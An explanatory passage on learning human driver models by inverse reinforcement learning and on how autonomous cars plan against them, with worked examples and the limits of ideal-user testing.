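# Human models learned by inverse reinforcement learning in human-robot interaction, and how plans built on them fare with real people

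## Why a robot needs a model of the person, and what an ideal user is

An autonomous car merging in front of a human driver needs to predict what that driver will do, as does any robot that shares a pavement or a workbench with people. A human model is the program that makes this prediction, and one way to build it is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). IRL takes recordings of how people behaved and infers a reward function, which is a formula that scores situations and actions, under which the recorded behaviour would have been a sensible way to score highly. The robot then predicts what the next person it meets will do by assuming that they will also try to score highly, and it plans its own actions around that prediction. Whether the plan works depends in part on how closely the real person fits that assumption.

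### The driver as obstacle and the driver who reacts

The simplest forecast treats the other driver as a moving obstacle. The car extrapolates her path, say at constant speed, and looks for a route that stays clear of it. Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018), in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, call this the traditional approach and accept that it is physically safe, but say it makes for defensive driving that other people find hard to read. On a crowded motorway, for example, if the autonomous car assumes that every car in the next lane will hold its speed, it predicts that a gap that is too short now will still be too short in five seconds, so it has to wait or drop in behind everyone. Human drivers often edge over instead, and the driver behind eases off, opening a gap that extrapolating the earlier traffic would not have predicted.

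*Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) included a human driver's reaction in the car's planning. The car merged in front of the driver to make her slow down. It blocked two lanes so that she would move to a third, and at an intersection it backed up slightly so that she would go first. These manoeuvres came from an optimisation that treated the driver's response as something the car could influence, and nobody had programmed them as signals.

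The drawback of the more assertive driving is that it depends on the forecast. Slotting in behind the traffic requires little of other drivers, but a car that moves towards a gap that does not yet exist needs the driver behind to brake. If the model is wrong about her, the manoeuvre is wrong too.

### The terms, through one merge

The *state* is the list of numbers that describes the situation at one moment. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, give each car four of them: two coordinates, a heading and a speed. An *action* is what a driver or a robot does in one time step, in this case a steering input and an acceleration. Together the two cars' actions turn the present state into the next one:

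x(t+1) = f( x(t), u_R(t), u_H(t) )

Here x is the state, u_R is the robot's action, u_H is the human's action, and f is the physics of the vehicles. A reacting driver's u_H changes with u_R, while a moving obstacle's does not. A *trajectory* is a sequence of states and actions through time, such as a recording of one person's merge or a plan for a merge.

The reward function assigns a score to each step of a trajectory. Driving researchers usually build it as a weighted sum:

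r_H = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_kφ_k

Each φ is a *feature*, a measurable quantity such as the distance to the next car or to the edge of the lane, and each w is that feature's weight for this driver. People choose the features, and IRL learns the weights. Writing the whole formula by hand is difficult. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, try it for a motorway merge, giving one point to an action that brings the two cars' speeds closer together and minus one to an action that moves them further apart. Their scoring rule omits the need to keep a safe distance from the cars ahead and behind, and the designer has to balance each such addition against the rest by trial and error.

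The robot also has a reward function. In a merge, it might favour reaching the new lane soon and penalise closeness to other vehicles. The outcome depends on both u_H and u_R, so the robot cannot score its own plan until it has predicted what the human will do. This is the basic reason it needs a model of her.

The car scores its plans only a limited distance ahead, called its *planning horizon*. It computes the best sequence of actions over that horizon, carries out the start of it, observes where both cars are, and then plans again from there. This replanning at every step is called *model predictive control*. It gives some protection against a bad forecast, because the car can observe that the other driver hasn't braked and pull back, but it gives less protection once the car is halfway into the gap.

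How a person responds to a robot depends on the weights in her reward function, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the autonomous car has begun to nudge over, and the driver behind can either hold her speed or slow by 3 metres per second. Her reward function has two features: speed lost, with a weight of −1 for each metre per second, and a dangerously small gap, with a weight of −10. Holding her speed scores −10 and braking scores −3, so she brakes and opens a gap for the car. Braking is her *best response*, the action that maximises her reward given what the robot does. If the weight on the small gap were −2 instead, holding her speed would score −2 and braking would still score −3. Her best response would then be to keep going, and the same nudge would lead to a near miss.

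Few researchers assume that people always pick the action with the highest reward. A common weaker assumption is that the person is *noisily rational*, meaning that she chooses each action with a probability that rises exponentially with its reward. In the example, the first driver then brakes about 99.9 per cent of the time and the second about 27 per cent, so the model still favours one action for each driver without ruling out the other.

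### Two uses of a learned reward

IRL serves two purposes, and the driving literature switches between them with little warning. The first is to give the robot a reward function to pursue itself. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving*, aim to learn from traffic data what human drivers try to optimise and give the autonomous vehicle the same objective, so that it drives in a way people find natural. The best-known early case that Arora and Doshi describe is a remote-controlled helicopter. IRL recovered an expert pilot's preferences over 24 features, and the helicopter learned advanced manoeuvres by optimising them.

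The other purpose is to predict what someone else will do. Arora and Doshi's examples include predicting the routes of taxi drivers and the movements of pedestrians, and a robot learning the preferences of patrolling guards in order to get past them.

A vehicle can need both a reward to pursue and a forecast of what other people will do, and these can come from different methods. *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (2022) uses a neural network to predict what the surrounding road users will do, and a reward function learned by IRL to score the car's own candidate plans. The network is a *black-box model* of other people, which means it is fitted directly to their behaviour without assuming that they pursue a reward. A paper about IRL and human-like driving may therefore contain no IRL model of the people the car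 will meet.

Errors in a learned reward have different consequences depending on how the robot uses it. If a car adopts the reward as its own and the weights are somewhat off, it drives in a somewhat different style from the demonstrator's, and engineers can test that style before anyone relies on it. If the car instead uses the reward to predict what she will do in the next lane, the weights have no effect on her behavior, so errors in them can make the prediction wrong. The mismatch between ideal and real users is therefore a problem for prediction.

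Arora and Doshi repeat an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell for predicting people's actions from a reward function instead of storing what they tend to do in each situation. A stored rule from states to actions, called a *policy*, may become useless after a slight change in the environment, whereas the preferences behind it carry over. This helps a robot car that is merging, because recordings of ordinary traffic contain few robots nudging into lanes. A policy learned from them offers the car little guidance, while a reward function lets it work out what a driver with those preferences would do. However, the car then relies on the model most in the situations for which it has the least data.

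### From Russell's problem to cars that nudge

According to a LessWrong explainer, Russell posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) in 1998, partly because humans and animals have no directly readable reward function. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave the first algorithms and named two purposes for them, acquiring a skill from a demonstrator and finding out what a natural system optimises. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a noisy version in which plans with higher reward are exponentially more likely, and tested it on GPS traces of more than 100,000 miles driven by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers. Given the start and end of a trip, the most likely route under their model shared on average about 79 per cent of its distance with the route actually driven, against 72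 per cent for a model that always predicted the fastest route. Ziebart, Ratliff and colleagues (2009), in *Planning-based Prediction for Pedestrians*, applied the approach to pedestrians so that a robot could weigh its own travel time against the disruption it caused them. The taxi drivers had no robot to respond to, but in their 2016 driving papers Sadigh and colleagues learned a driver's reward function by IRL and had the car take her reactions into account when planning its moves. The 2018 journal article combined and extended those papers.

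### Ideal users, simulated users and real users

The term *ideal user* comes from the second of those 2016 papers, on information gathering. Sadigh and colleagues wanted a car to nudge towards a nearby driver and watch her response to find out whether she was attentive or distracted. Attention is an *internal state*, something about the person that the robot cannot observe directly. The researchers ran the car first against a program and then against people, and their plots show the "ideal user model" in dotted lines and the real users in solid lines.

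An ideal user is a simulated person who acts exactly as the robot's model assumes, usually by maximising the learned reward. "Ideal" describes the fit to the model, so an ideal user can still behave badly. One of the ideal users in that study was a distracted driver who was more likely to run into other cars. Sadigh and colleagues created her by learning a model of one generic driver from demonstrations and then lowering the weights on collision avoidance by hand.

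*Simulated user* is a wider term that covers any program standing in for a person in training or testing. Many simulated users have no learned reward. The 2022 planning paper mentions an earlier simulation by the same researchers in which surrounding vehicles replayed recorded movements until the planned car affected them, and then followed the intelligent driver model, a standard car-following formula. A *real user* is a person who interacts with the robot, in a laboratory or outside it.

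If a robot plans on the assumption that people maximise a certain reward, and is tested with a simulated person who maximises that same reward, the test can show whether the planning works. It can't show whether the assumption is true, because the simulated person was programmed to fit it. Good results with ideal users therefore don't show how well the robot will do with real people.

### Three gaps between the model and the person

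The phrase "the model is wrong about people" covers three separate failures, and evidence about one of them often says little about the others.

The learned reward may differ from the person's actual motives because, as Ng and Russell saw at the outset, many reward functions fit any given behaviour. Arora and Doshi give the extreme case of a function that assigns zero to everything, which makes all actions equally good and any recorded behaviour optimal. Algorithms have ways of choosing among the candidates, but the function they choose need not be the one the person was following. For some purposes this does no harm. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a learner can perform nearly as well as the expert, judged by the expert's own reward function, without recovering that function.

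That result is less reassuring for prediction. A driver who keeps a long distance from the car ahead may be cautious, saving fuel, or thinking about something else. Reward functions for all three could fit an uneventful recording equally well, yet predict different reactions when an autonomous car moves into the gap. A wrong account of her motives may still predict her behavior well in the kinds of situations the recordings cover, but a robot that plans to provoke reactions tends to leave those situations.

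Another gap lies between how the ideal user behaves and how a study participant behaves, whatever her motives. The person at the steering wheel may depart from what the program would have done because she sees the robot late, misreads what it is doing, or changes her mind halfway. Some of these departures can be captured by changing the model's weights. Others make the model *misspecified*, which means that no setting of its parameters could reproduce what she does. Sadigh and colleagues list such possibilities among the limits of their work. They treated driving style as constant, but note that a defensive driver might turn aggressive because the robot keeps probing her. They also concede that the reward function for each type of driver might be inaccurate. User studies with real participants examine this gap and are the main reason it is known.

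The last gap is between study participants and people in ordinary life. In the information-gathering study, eight people aged 21 to 26 drove in a two-dimensional simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. They were attentive, or distracted by a phone game, because the researchers had asked them to be, and they had no risk of injury or of being late for work. A driver in a real car with a child in the back seat may well give way sooner, or she may be less willing to tolerate a vehicle that keeps edging towards her. Sadigh and colleagues had not tested whether people would accept such probing.

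The researchers also used a simulator to collect the demonstrations from which they learned the generic driver model, a practice Sadigh describes for this line of work in general in *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*. A model trained this way could closely match simulator participants and still be wrong about how people drive on real roads, and a laboratory study would not reveal the error. Recordings of real traffic offer a way to check. Yet *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (2021) reports that nobody had validated a driver model of this type in the five years since the first of these cars, and it set out to do so with a replica of the 2016 model.

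## How a reward function is learned from recorded behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning searches for the weights in a driver's reward function that make the recorded driving most probable. The search is automatic, but researchers choose the recordings and features beforehand, and the result depends heavily on those choices.

### Recordings and features

The recordings come from simulators or real roads. For their information-gathering study, Sadigh and colleagues recorded people driving in a simulator among several autonomous cars. Those cars followed precomputed routes and never reacted to the human driver, so the recordings show how the driver responded to traffic but contain no mutual adjustment. Recordings from public roads do contain it. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) uses 153 left lane changes on Interstate 80 near Emeryville, California, 100 to learn the weights and 53 to test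 them. *Modeling Human Driving Behavior in Highway Scenario using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Lv and Wu, 2020) uses 15 minutes of morning traffic on about 640 metres of US Highway 101. Each driver passes through the camera's view quickly, so such recordings contain little data about any one person.

Most driver models of this kind use some version of these features:

| Feature | Typical formula | Usual sign of the weight |
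|---|---|---|
| Speed | (v − v_d)², the squared difference from a preferred speed v_d | negative |
| Lane centre | exp(−c(y_lc − y)²), highest in the middle of a lane | positive |
| Road edge | exp(−c(y_rb − y)²), highest at the road boundary | negative |
| Closeness to other cars | a bell-shaped bump centred on each other car | negative |
| Control effort | squared steering plus squared acceleration | negative |

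Here y is the car's position across the road, y_lc and y_rb are the positions of the lane centre and the road boundary, and c sets how sharply a feature's value falls. The first four formulas follow *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*, in which Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink rebuilt the 2016 driver model.

People also have to supply the constants inside the features. Siebinga and his co-authors chose the widths of the bumps by trying combinations on the first 15 recordings. They settled on a standard deviation of 1.4 metres across the road for the closeness feature, so a car that stays in the next lane barely lowers the driver's reward. They could not know each driver's preferred speed, so they used the highest speed in her recording.

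The learned reward can only represent motives that its features cover. For example, German drivers must return to the right-hand lane when it is free, but none of the four features in the rebuilt model covers that rule, so the researchers left out lane changes to the right. If they had kept them, the search could only have fitted those changes through the weights on speed or closeness, and those weights would have been wrong.

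Researchers can also test whether drivers care about something by adding a feature for it. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* compares rewards learned with and without a courtesy feature, which measures the inconvenience a driver causes to others. Huang and his co-authors added a feature for the travel efficiency that other vehicles lose because of the driver's manoeuvre, and concluded that it helped to explain how people interact on the road.

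### From rewards to probabilities

Once the features are fixed, each setting of the weights gives a total reward R_H for any sequence of human actions u_H, found by adding up the reward at each step. The noisily rational model turns this total into a probability. Sadigh and colleagues write it as P(u_H | x, u_R) ∝ exp(R_H), or in full:

P(u_H | x, u_R) = exp( R_H(x, u_R, u_H) ) / Z

The normalising term Z is the sum of exp(R_H) over everything the driver could have done in that situation, and it makes the probabilities add up to one. Without it, the search could improve the fit to any recording by raising the reward of every action at once. Z ensures that a change in the weights helps only if it favours what the driver did over what she could have done instead.

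A case with two possible actions shows the whole calculation. Suppose a robot car edges in front of a driver 100 times, in much the same way each time, and she yields on 80 of them. Yielding costs her w_d for the delay, and not yielding costs her w_c for the closeness, so the two rewards are −w_d and −w_c. The model gives

P(yield) = exp(−w_d) / ( exp(−w_d) + exp(−w_c) ) = 1 / ( 1 + exp(−(w_c − w_d)) )

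The recordings are most probable when this equals the observed share, 0.8. The odds of yielding are then 0.8 to 0.2, or four to one, so exp(w_c − w_d) = 4 and

w_c − w_d = ln 4 ≈ 1.39

The calculation identifies only the difference between the costs. Costs of 1 for delay and 2.39 for closeness fit the 100 encounters as well as costs of 3 and 4.39. The difference is also uncertain with so few encounters. Its 95 per cent interval runs from roughly 0.9 to 1.9, which corresponds to yielding between 71 and 87 per cent of the time. If she had yielded all 100 times, no finite difference would have fit best, because a larger one would always have made the recordings slightly more probable.

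A model that always takes the best action uses even less of this information. Yielding gives her more reward, so such a model predicts that she will yield every time, although she did not in one encounter out of five. Sadigh and colleagues assume noisy choice when the car interprets what a driver has just done, but they use the always-best model when the car plans, so it predicts the single sequence of actions that maximises her reward.

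When the reward is a weighted sum of many features, the search adjusts the weights by a rule that Huang and colleagues set out. For each feature, the computer takes the average value in the recordings and subtracts the average the model predicts under the current weights. If the recorded drivers stayed further from other cars than the model predicts, the search increases the penalty for closeness. It stops when the averages match, just as the search in the two-action model stops when the predicted share of yields reaches 0.8.

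### When the actions are continuous

Z had two terms in that example. Ziebart and colleagues could also compute it for the Pittsburgh taxi drivers, because a road network offers a limited number of turns. But a driver with a steering wheel and pedals can choose any value within a range at every moment, so Z becomes an integral over all possible sequences of actions. Even a coarse approximation with ten settings for steering and ten for acceleration has 100 possible actions per step, which makes ten billion sequences over five steps. The probabilities of all these sequences change with each new set of weights tried.

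Algorithms can avoid listing the sequences by dividing the states into a grid and working backwards from the end. However, Levine and Koltun point out in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples* (2012) that the computation this requires grows exponentially with the number of quantities that describe the state. In their tests, the grid version of maximum entropy IRL became impractical for simulated robot arms with more than two links. The state of a two-link arm consists of four numbers, while the state of two cars already requires eight.

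Levine and Koltun's solution is to look only at the neighbourhood of what the driver actually did. Write r(u) for the total reward of the recorded actions u. The *gradient* g measures how that total changes if each action changes slightly, including the effect on where the car ends up later. The *Hessian* H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the reward curves. For a nearby alternative ũ, a standard second-order expansion gives

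r(ũ) ≈ r(u) + (ũ − u)ᵀ g + ½ (ũ − u)ᵀ H (ũ − u)

Putting this into the formula for P makes the problem much easier. The term r(u) appears both above and below the line and cancels. What remains in Z is the integral of the exponential of a quadratic, which is a bell curve in several dimensions, and mathematicians know the area under such a curve exactly. The result is

log P(u | x) ≈ ½ gᵀ H⁻¹ g + ½ log |−H| − (d/2) log 2π

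where d is the number of action values in the sequence and |−H| is the determinant of −H. The term with the gradient is zero when the recorded actions sit exactly on a peak of the reward, and negative otherwise, so it counts against weights under which the driver could have done better with a small correction. The term with the determinant favours steep peaks, meaning weights under which small deviations would have cost her a lot.

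Suppose a driver chooses a single acceleration a, and her reward is −(k/2)(a − m)². The slope is −k(a − m) and the curvature is −k, so the formula gives exactly the normal distribution with mean m and variance 1/k. If her recorded accelerations cluster tightly around m, the search returns a large k, meaning she cares a good deal about staying close to m.

This method needs much less computation than the grid, because the computer uses only the derivatives along the recorded path and doesn't have to solve the driver's planning problem. Computing time grows with the cube of the recording's length, or only in proportion to the length if the researchers also approximate the physics with linear equations. Sadigh and colleagues used this method to learn their generic driver. The features have to be smooth, because a penalty that jumps from zero to its full value as a wheel crosses the line has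 no useful derivative there.

### Why the fitting can fail

The approximation works only if the reward curves downwards around the recorded actions. If it curves upwards, the quadratic grows without limit away from the driver's actions, so the area under its exponential is infinite and no probability distribution exists. In the one-action example, k is then negative, and the formula includes the logarithm of a negative number. With several actions, the reward has to curve downwards in every direction. Checking the sign of the determinant isn't enough to confirm this, because the effects of two upward-curving directions on the sign cancel out.

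The speed feature, (v − v_d)², needs a negative weight to produce a reward that peaks at the driver's preferred speed. A positive weight turns the peak into a valley, and the model then describes someone who is rewarded for departing from that speed. IRL allows either sign because it has to learn whether people seek or avoid a feature. Siebinga and colleagues traced most of their failed fits, about two recordings in five, to a search that was heading for a positive speed weight. Using the driver's highest speed as her preferred speed probably contributed, because she spends most of a recording below it, and the recording then looks like a series of departures from what she supposedly wants. They suggest that the speed feature may be unsuitable for real traffic, or that the search should restrict the sign of the weight.

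Levine and Koltun had anticipated a version of this problem, because the search must start where the formula has a value. They add a dummy feature with no slope and a constant downward curvature, and double its weight until every recording lies on a peak. The search then gradually reduces that weight to zero, so the dummy feature does not affect the final reward.

### What a local fit leaves out

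Looking only at the neighbourhood of the recording makes it possible to learn from a demonstrator who makes good local choices but follows a poor overall plan. Levine and Koltun give the example of a skilled driver who takes each turn perfectly on a poor route. In a simulated navigation task with a known true reward, their method learned the right behaviour from such examples. Standard maximum entropy IRL did not, however many examples were used, because it treated the poor routes as evidence about what the demonstrator wanted.

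For a merging car, the same property is a weakness. A driver can let the robot in or accelerate past it, and her reward has a separate peak for each option, with low-reward near-collisions in between. If the recording shows her yielding, the local fit finds weights that make yielding better than yielding slightly earlier or braking slightly harder, but it does not compare the height of that peak with the other. Recordings of drivers who accelerated help to some extent, as long as the same weights have to explain both choices. But the robot mostly needs to know which of the two she will choose, and the formula does not address this directly.

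Levine and Koltun tested their method on three driving styles in a simulator. From sixteen 13-second examples, they learned rewards for an aggressive driver who cut others off, an evasive driver and a tailgater, then compared the resulting driving with recordings they had held back. The aggressive driver averaged 158.2 kilometres per hour and her model 158.1. The tailgater's model was slower than the person, at 97.5 against 115.3, but like the person it spent most of its time close behind other cars. These results show that the method can capture a driving style, but they are averages over whole drives, so they are weak evidence of whether the model would brake when the person brakes.

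### Sampling, and rewards represented by neural networks

Another way to handle Z is to replace the integral with a sum over a set of plausible trajectories. Huang and colleagues generate candidates as smooth curves, each leading to a different target speed and either staying in the lane or changing it. They then model the driver as choosing noisily among these candidates. Wu and colleagues also sample trajectories, and they tested their version on real driving both with and without interaction between vehicles. Unlike the local method, sampling compares changing lanes with staying in the lane, but it considers only the candidates the researchers generated.

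A recording of a driver who stayed in her lane doesn't show how other drivers would have reacted had she moved. Huang and colleagues simulate these reactions by having surrounding vehicles brake for her when necessary, and they assume that she foresees the reactions accurately. Their model of one driver therefore includes a model of the drivers around her. Using this approach, learning separate reward weights for each person reduced the error in matching human driving by 24 per cent compared with one set of weights for everyone.

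Sampling also makes it possible to replace the weighted sum. In *Guided Cost Learning*, Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016) used a neural network instead for robots that control the torque of each joint, partly because good features are hard to design by hand. *Energy-Based Continuous Inverse Optimal Control* (2019) applies the approach to driving, with one car and with several, and tries both a weighted sum and a neural network. It draws its alternatives by *Langevin sampling*, which starts from a sequence of actions and repeatedly moves it towards higher reward while adding random noise.

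A neural-network reward still differs from a black-box model because the method assumes that the driver acts to score highly on it, but the reward can take more shapes. Levine and Koltun saw milder effects of this flexibility when they compared a weighted sum with a more flexible function. The weighted sum needed fewer examples when the features were good, while the flexible function could work with much cruder features. Needing fewer examples is a considerable advantage when a driver appears on camera for a few seconds.

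The newest of these fitting methods dates from 2020, so sampling and neural-network rewards were available for driving by then. Laboratories and carmakers may prefer other methods in 2025 and 2026.

### Several rewards for the same behaviour

A better fitting method would still leave part of the reward undetermined. Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Adding the same constant to the reward of every action doesn't change what a person does, which is why only the difference between w_c and w_d mattered. For someone who always takes the best action, doubling all the weights doesn't change behaviour either.

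Multiplying the reward by a constant does change how a noisily rational driver behaves. Doubling the reward difference from 1.39 to 2.77 would raise her rate of yielding from 80 to 94 per cent. The weights therefore reflect both how much she cares about closeness and how consistently she acts on it. Writing exp(βR_H), where a higher β means fewer mistakes, separates the two in the notation, but the recordings determine only the product of β and the reward difference. A driver who cares a lot about closeness but acts on it inconsistently can yield 80 per cent of the time, just like one who cares less but is more consistent.

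In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that this is a general problem. They describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns that reward into behaviour and includes all of the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R). For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function.

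A driver who always brakes when a car cuts in may want to avoid a collision and be good at it. She may also want nothing and brake by reflex, or want a collision and consistently choose the action that serves this aim worst. The last explanation is absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simpler explanations does not help to exclude it. Reversing both the reward and the planner in the sensible explanation lengthens its description only slightly, so the absurd one is about as simple. Explanations in which the person has no aims, or in which her reward is to do whatever she does, are among the simplest.

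Two parts of their argument are weaker. Simplicity depends on the programming language used to measure it, so their result about simplicity holds only for languages they consider reasonable. They also claim that a sensible account of a person's aims and errors is far from the simplest available, but this is a conjecture, which they support with examples from psychology. The basic result does not depend on either part, and it means that anyone who infers a reward has to add assumptions about how people make mistakes.

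Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) assumes that people are noisily rational, meaning that their mistakes are random and serious ones are rare. This rules out the possibility that a driver who keeps avoiding collisions wants one. But if a person's mistakes are systematic, IRL attributes them to her preferences. For example, a driver who regularly underestimates how fast cars approach from behind will pull out into small gaps, and IRL will infer that she does not mind small gaps.

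### Whether a predictor needs the right reward

A good reply is that the merging car only has to predict what the driver will do, not work out what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann's set-up supports this reply, because it assumes an observer who can already predict the person's behaviour perfectly in every situation. The danger they describe is for a machine meant to serve someone's aims, which cannot, without further assumptions, rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst possible one. A car that only has to predict braking can use any of the three accounts of the braking driver, since they all predict that she will brake.

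The reply can fail once the robot leaves the situations in the recordings. Suppose the robot merges more slowly, so that yielding delays the driver twice as long, while not yielding brings the cars just as close as before. If her original costs for delay and closeness were 1 and 2.39, yielding now has a cost of 2, and she yields about 60 per cent of the time. If they were 3 and 4.39, yielding has a cost of 6, and she yields about 17 per cent of the time. The slow merge is a reasonable gamble in the first case but reckless in the second, even though both sets of costs fitted the original 100 near-merges perfectly.

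Mistaking an error for a preference has the same effect. A driver who misjudges the speed of approaching cars and a driver who doesn't mind small gaps look identical in ordinary traffic. But if a robot car approaches slowly enough for anyone to judge its speed, only the driver who doesn't mind small gaps will still pull out in front of it.

In *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, Levine, Popović and Koltun learned rewards in one simulated world and tested them in four new ones, because a reward built on the wrong features can do well where it was learned and badly elsewhere. One task used a grid of coloured objects in which only some of the colours affected the true reward. Their method, which learns how relevant each feature is, carried over well to new grids. That is encouraging for IRL, but the new grids were rearrangements of the same kinds of object under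 the same true reward, and the simulated demonstrator made only the random kind of mistake that the method assumes.

Recording more varied encounters can remove some of the ambiguity. With another 100 near-merges at the longer delay, researchers could easily distinguish a driver who yields 60 times from one who yields 17 times. More recordings of the original manoeuvre would not help, because both sets of costs predict 80 yields in every 100. To learn how a driver trades delay against closeness, researchers need encounters in which the two vary separately. They may have to create those encounters themselves to study reactions to an assertive robot.

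## How the robot plans against the learned model

A learned reward function lets the robot predict how a driver will respond to a given manoeuvre of its own. The robot still has to choose a manoeuvre, and the prediction changes with each option it considers. Sadigh and colleagues formulated this choice as an optimisation problem in 2016, and many planners published in 2025 and 2026 still use this structure.

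### One optimisation inside another

Let R_R be the robot's total reward over its planning horizon, R_H the human's total reward, and u_R and u_H their sequences of actions. The robot looks for

u_R* = arg max over u_R of R_R( x, u_R, u_H*(x, u_R) )

where

u_H*(x, u_R) = arg max over u_H of R_H( x, u_R, u_H )

"Arg max" means the choice that makes the expression largest. The second line is the human's best response, and it depends on u_R. The computer therefore has to solve the human's planning problem before it can score each of its many candidate plans.

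Sadigh and colleagues treat the two cars together as an *underactuated* system, one in which the controller can command only some of the movements directly. The robot commands its own steering and acceleration, and it affects the other car only through the driver's response. Game theorists would call this a *Stackelberg game*, in which a leader, here the robot, commits to a move and a follower, here the human, then does the best she can.

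### The assumption that the human knows the plan

The driver's best action depends on what the robot is about to do, which depends on what it predicts she will do, which depends on what she expects of it, and this could continue forever without some further assumption. Game theory deals with this by looking for a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of plans where neither side could do better by changing only its own plan.

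In the doctoral thesis *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, which describes the 2016 work at length, Sadigh (2017) starts from this full game but then abandons it. Solving it takes too much computation even when states and actions are discrete, and Sadigh knew of no method for continuous ones. It is also unclear which equilibrium to select. People also do not solve games in everyday tasks, so even an exact solution might describe their behavior poorly.

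Sadigh instead assumes that the driver extrapolates the robot's plan from what it has done so far, treats that plan as fixed, and responds to it. The thesis then sets the driver's extrapolation equal to the robot's actual plan, u_R. The driver therefore knows u_R and the robot can compute the driver's response to it, so neither has to guess. Sadigh justifies this on the grounds that the horizon is short enough for a person to see what is coming. In the simulations for *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, which uses the same human model, the horizon was ten steps of 0.1 seconds, so the driver had to foresee one second of the robot's driving.

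Even over one second, it is generous to assume that the driver knows the robot's plan. A car that has moved 20 centimetres towards the lane marking may be starting to merge or may just be drifting. The driver in the model knows which it is and can brake at once, while a real driver may need to see more of the manoeuvre. If so, a robot that plans with this model expects the driver to brake earlier than a real driver would.

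The assumption also rules out any attempt by the driver to influence the robot. A driver who does not want to let the car in can close the gap before it moves, so that merging is no longer worthwhile. *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018), which Sadigh co-wrote, criticizes such planners for treating the human as a pure follower. According to the thesis, the model would fail in adversarial situations but is useful enough for day-to-day driving.

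Under model predictive control, the robot solves this whole problem again at every step. Each time, the modeled driver knows the newest plan, including parts that the robot may revise a tenth of a second later. Replanning corrects the positions and speeds but not the driver's reward function. If she has failed to brake, the robot plans again from a smaller gap and may still predict that she is about to brake.

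### How the response changes with the plan

The robot searches for a good plan by starting with some sequence of actions and repeatedly adjusting it in the direction that raises its reward. Sadigh uses a standard algorithm for this, called L-BFGS, which needs the gradient of the robot's reward:

dR_R/du_R = (∂R_R/∂u_H)(du_H*/du_R) + ∂R_R/∂u_R

The last term is the direct effect of the robot's actions on its own reward, and the product before it is the effect that passes through the driver. The sensitivity of her response to the robot's plan, du_H*/du_R, is difficult to compute because u_H* is the result of a search and has no formula to differentiate. The computer could change each robot action slightly and solve her problem again each time, but with ten time steps and two controls, that means twenty extra solutions for every adjustment of the plan.

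Sadigh and colleagues avoid this with *implicit differentiation*. At her best response, no small change in the driver's actions can increase her reward, so the gradient of her reward is zero:

∂R_H/∂u_H = 0 at u_H = u_H*(x, u_R)

This is true whatever the robot does. As u_R changes, the left-hand side therefore stays at zero, and its derivative with respect to u_R must be zero too. The robot's plan enters the expression both directly and through u_H*, so the chain rule gives

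(∂²R_H/∂u_H²)(du_H*/du_R) + ∂²R_H/∂u_H∂u_R = 0

and rearranging gives the sensitivity:

du_H*/du_R = − (∂²R_H/∂u_H²)⁻¹ (∂²R_H/∂u_H∂u_R)

The mixed derivative on the right measures how strongly a change in the robot's plan pushes the driver towards a different action. The inverse of the curvature measures how readily she responds. If her reward falls off steeply around her preferred action, the curvature is large and her action changes little. The computer calculates both quantities from the formula for R_H after solving her optimization problem once, which makes planning close to real-time.

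The derivation needs a smooth reward with a proper peak, and it assumes that nothing limits the driver's actions. If she is already braking as hard as the car can, her reward might still increase with harder braking, in which case the gradient isn't zero. Like the local fitting method, the formula follows a single peak, so it can't show whether a slightly larger nudge would make her accelerate past the robot instead of yielding.

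### An intrusion, worked through

An invented example with one number for each side shows the whole calculation. A driver chooses her speed u and would like it to be 10. The robot chooses a, which measures how far it intrudes into her lane. Her reward is

R_H = −(u − 10)² − 2kau

The constant k describes how much an intrusion makes her want to slow down. Setting the derivative −2(u − 10) − 2ka to zero gives her best response, u* = 10 − ka. The sensitivity formula gives the same slope, du*/da = −k, because the curvature is −2 and the mixed derivative is −2k.

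Suppose the robot gains one point for every unit by which she slows down and pays a²/2 for intruding:

R_R = (10 − u) − a²/2

Substituting her best response into this gives ka − a²/2, which is largest at a = k. If IRL estimates k = 2, the robot chooses a = 2, predicts that she will slow to 6, and predicts a gain of 4 − 2 = 2.

If her real k is 0.5, she slows only to 9. The robot gains 1 for the slowing and loses 2 for the intrusion, for a total of −1, whereas staying in its lane would have given it 0. A robot that treated her as a moving obstacle would have assumed a sensitivity of zero and stayed out, so in this case a bad model of her reactions is worse than no model.

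In this example, the dangerous mistake is overestimating k, which measures how much people will give way. A robot that has learned the value k̂ intrudes by k̂ and receives k̂(k − k̂/2), which is negative whenever the real k is less than half of k̂. A robot that underestimates k intrudes less than would be best but still does better than staying put. The size of the loss comes from invented numbers, so real losses have to be measured on real tasks.

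Replanning would not help this robot, because its choice of a depends only on the learned k. Even after observing a speed of 9 where it had predicted 6, it would intrude by 2 again and lose another point at each step until its estimate of k changed.

### Manoeuvres that nobody programmed

In the simulations that Sadigh describes, the robot's basic reward resembled the learned human one, favouring speed and penalising collisions. The researchers added a term for something they wanted the human to do, and relied on optimisation to find how the robot could bring it about.

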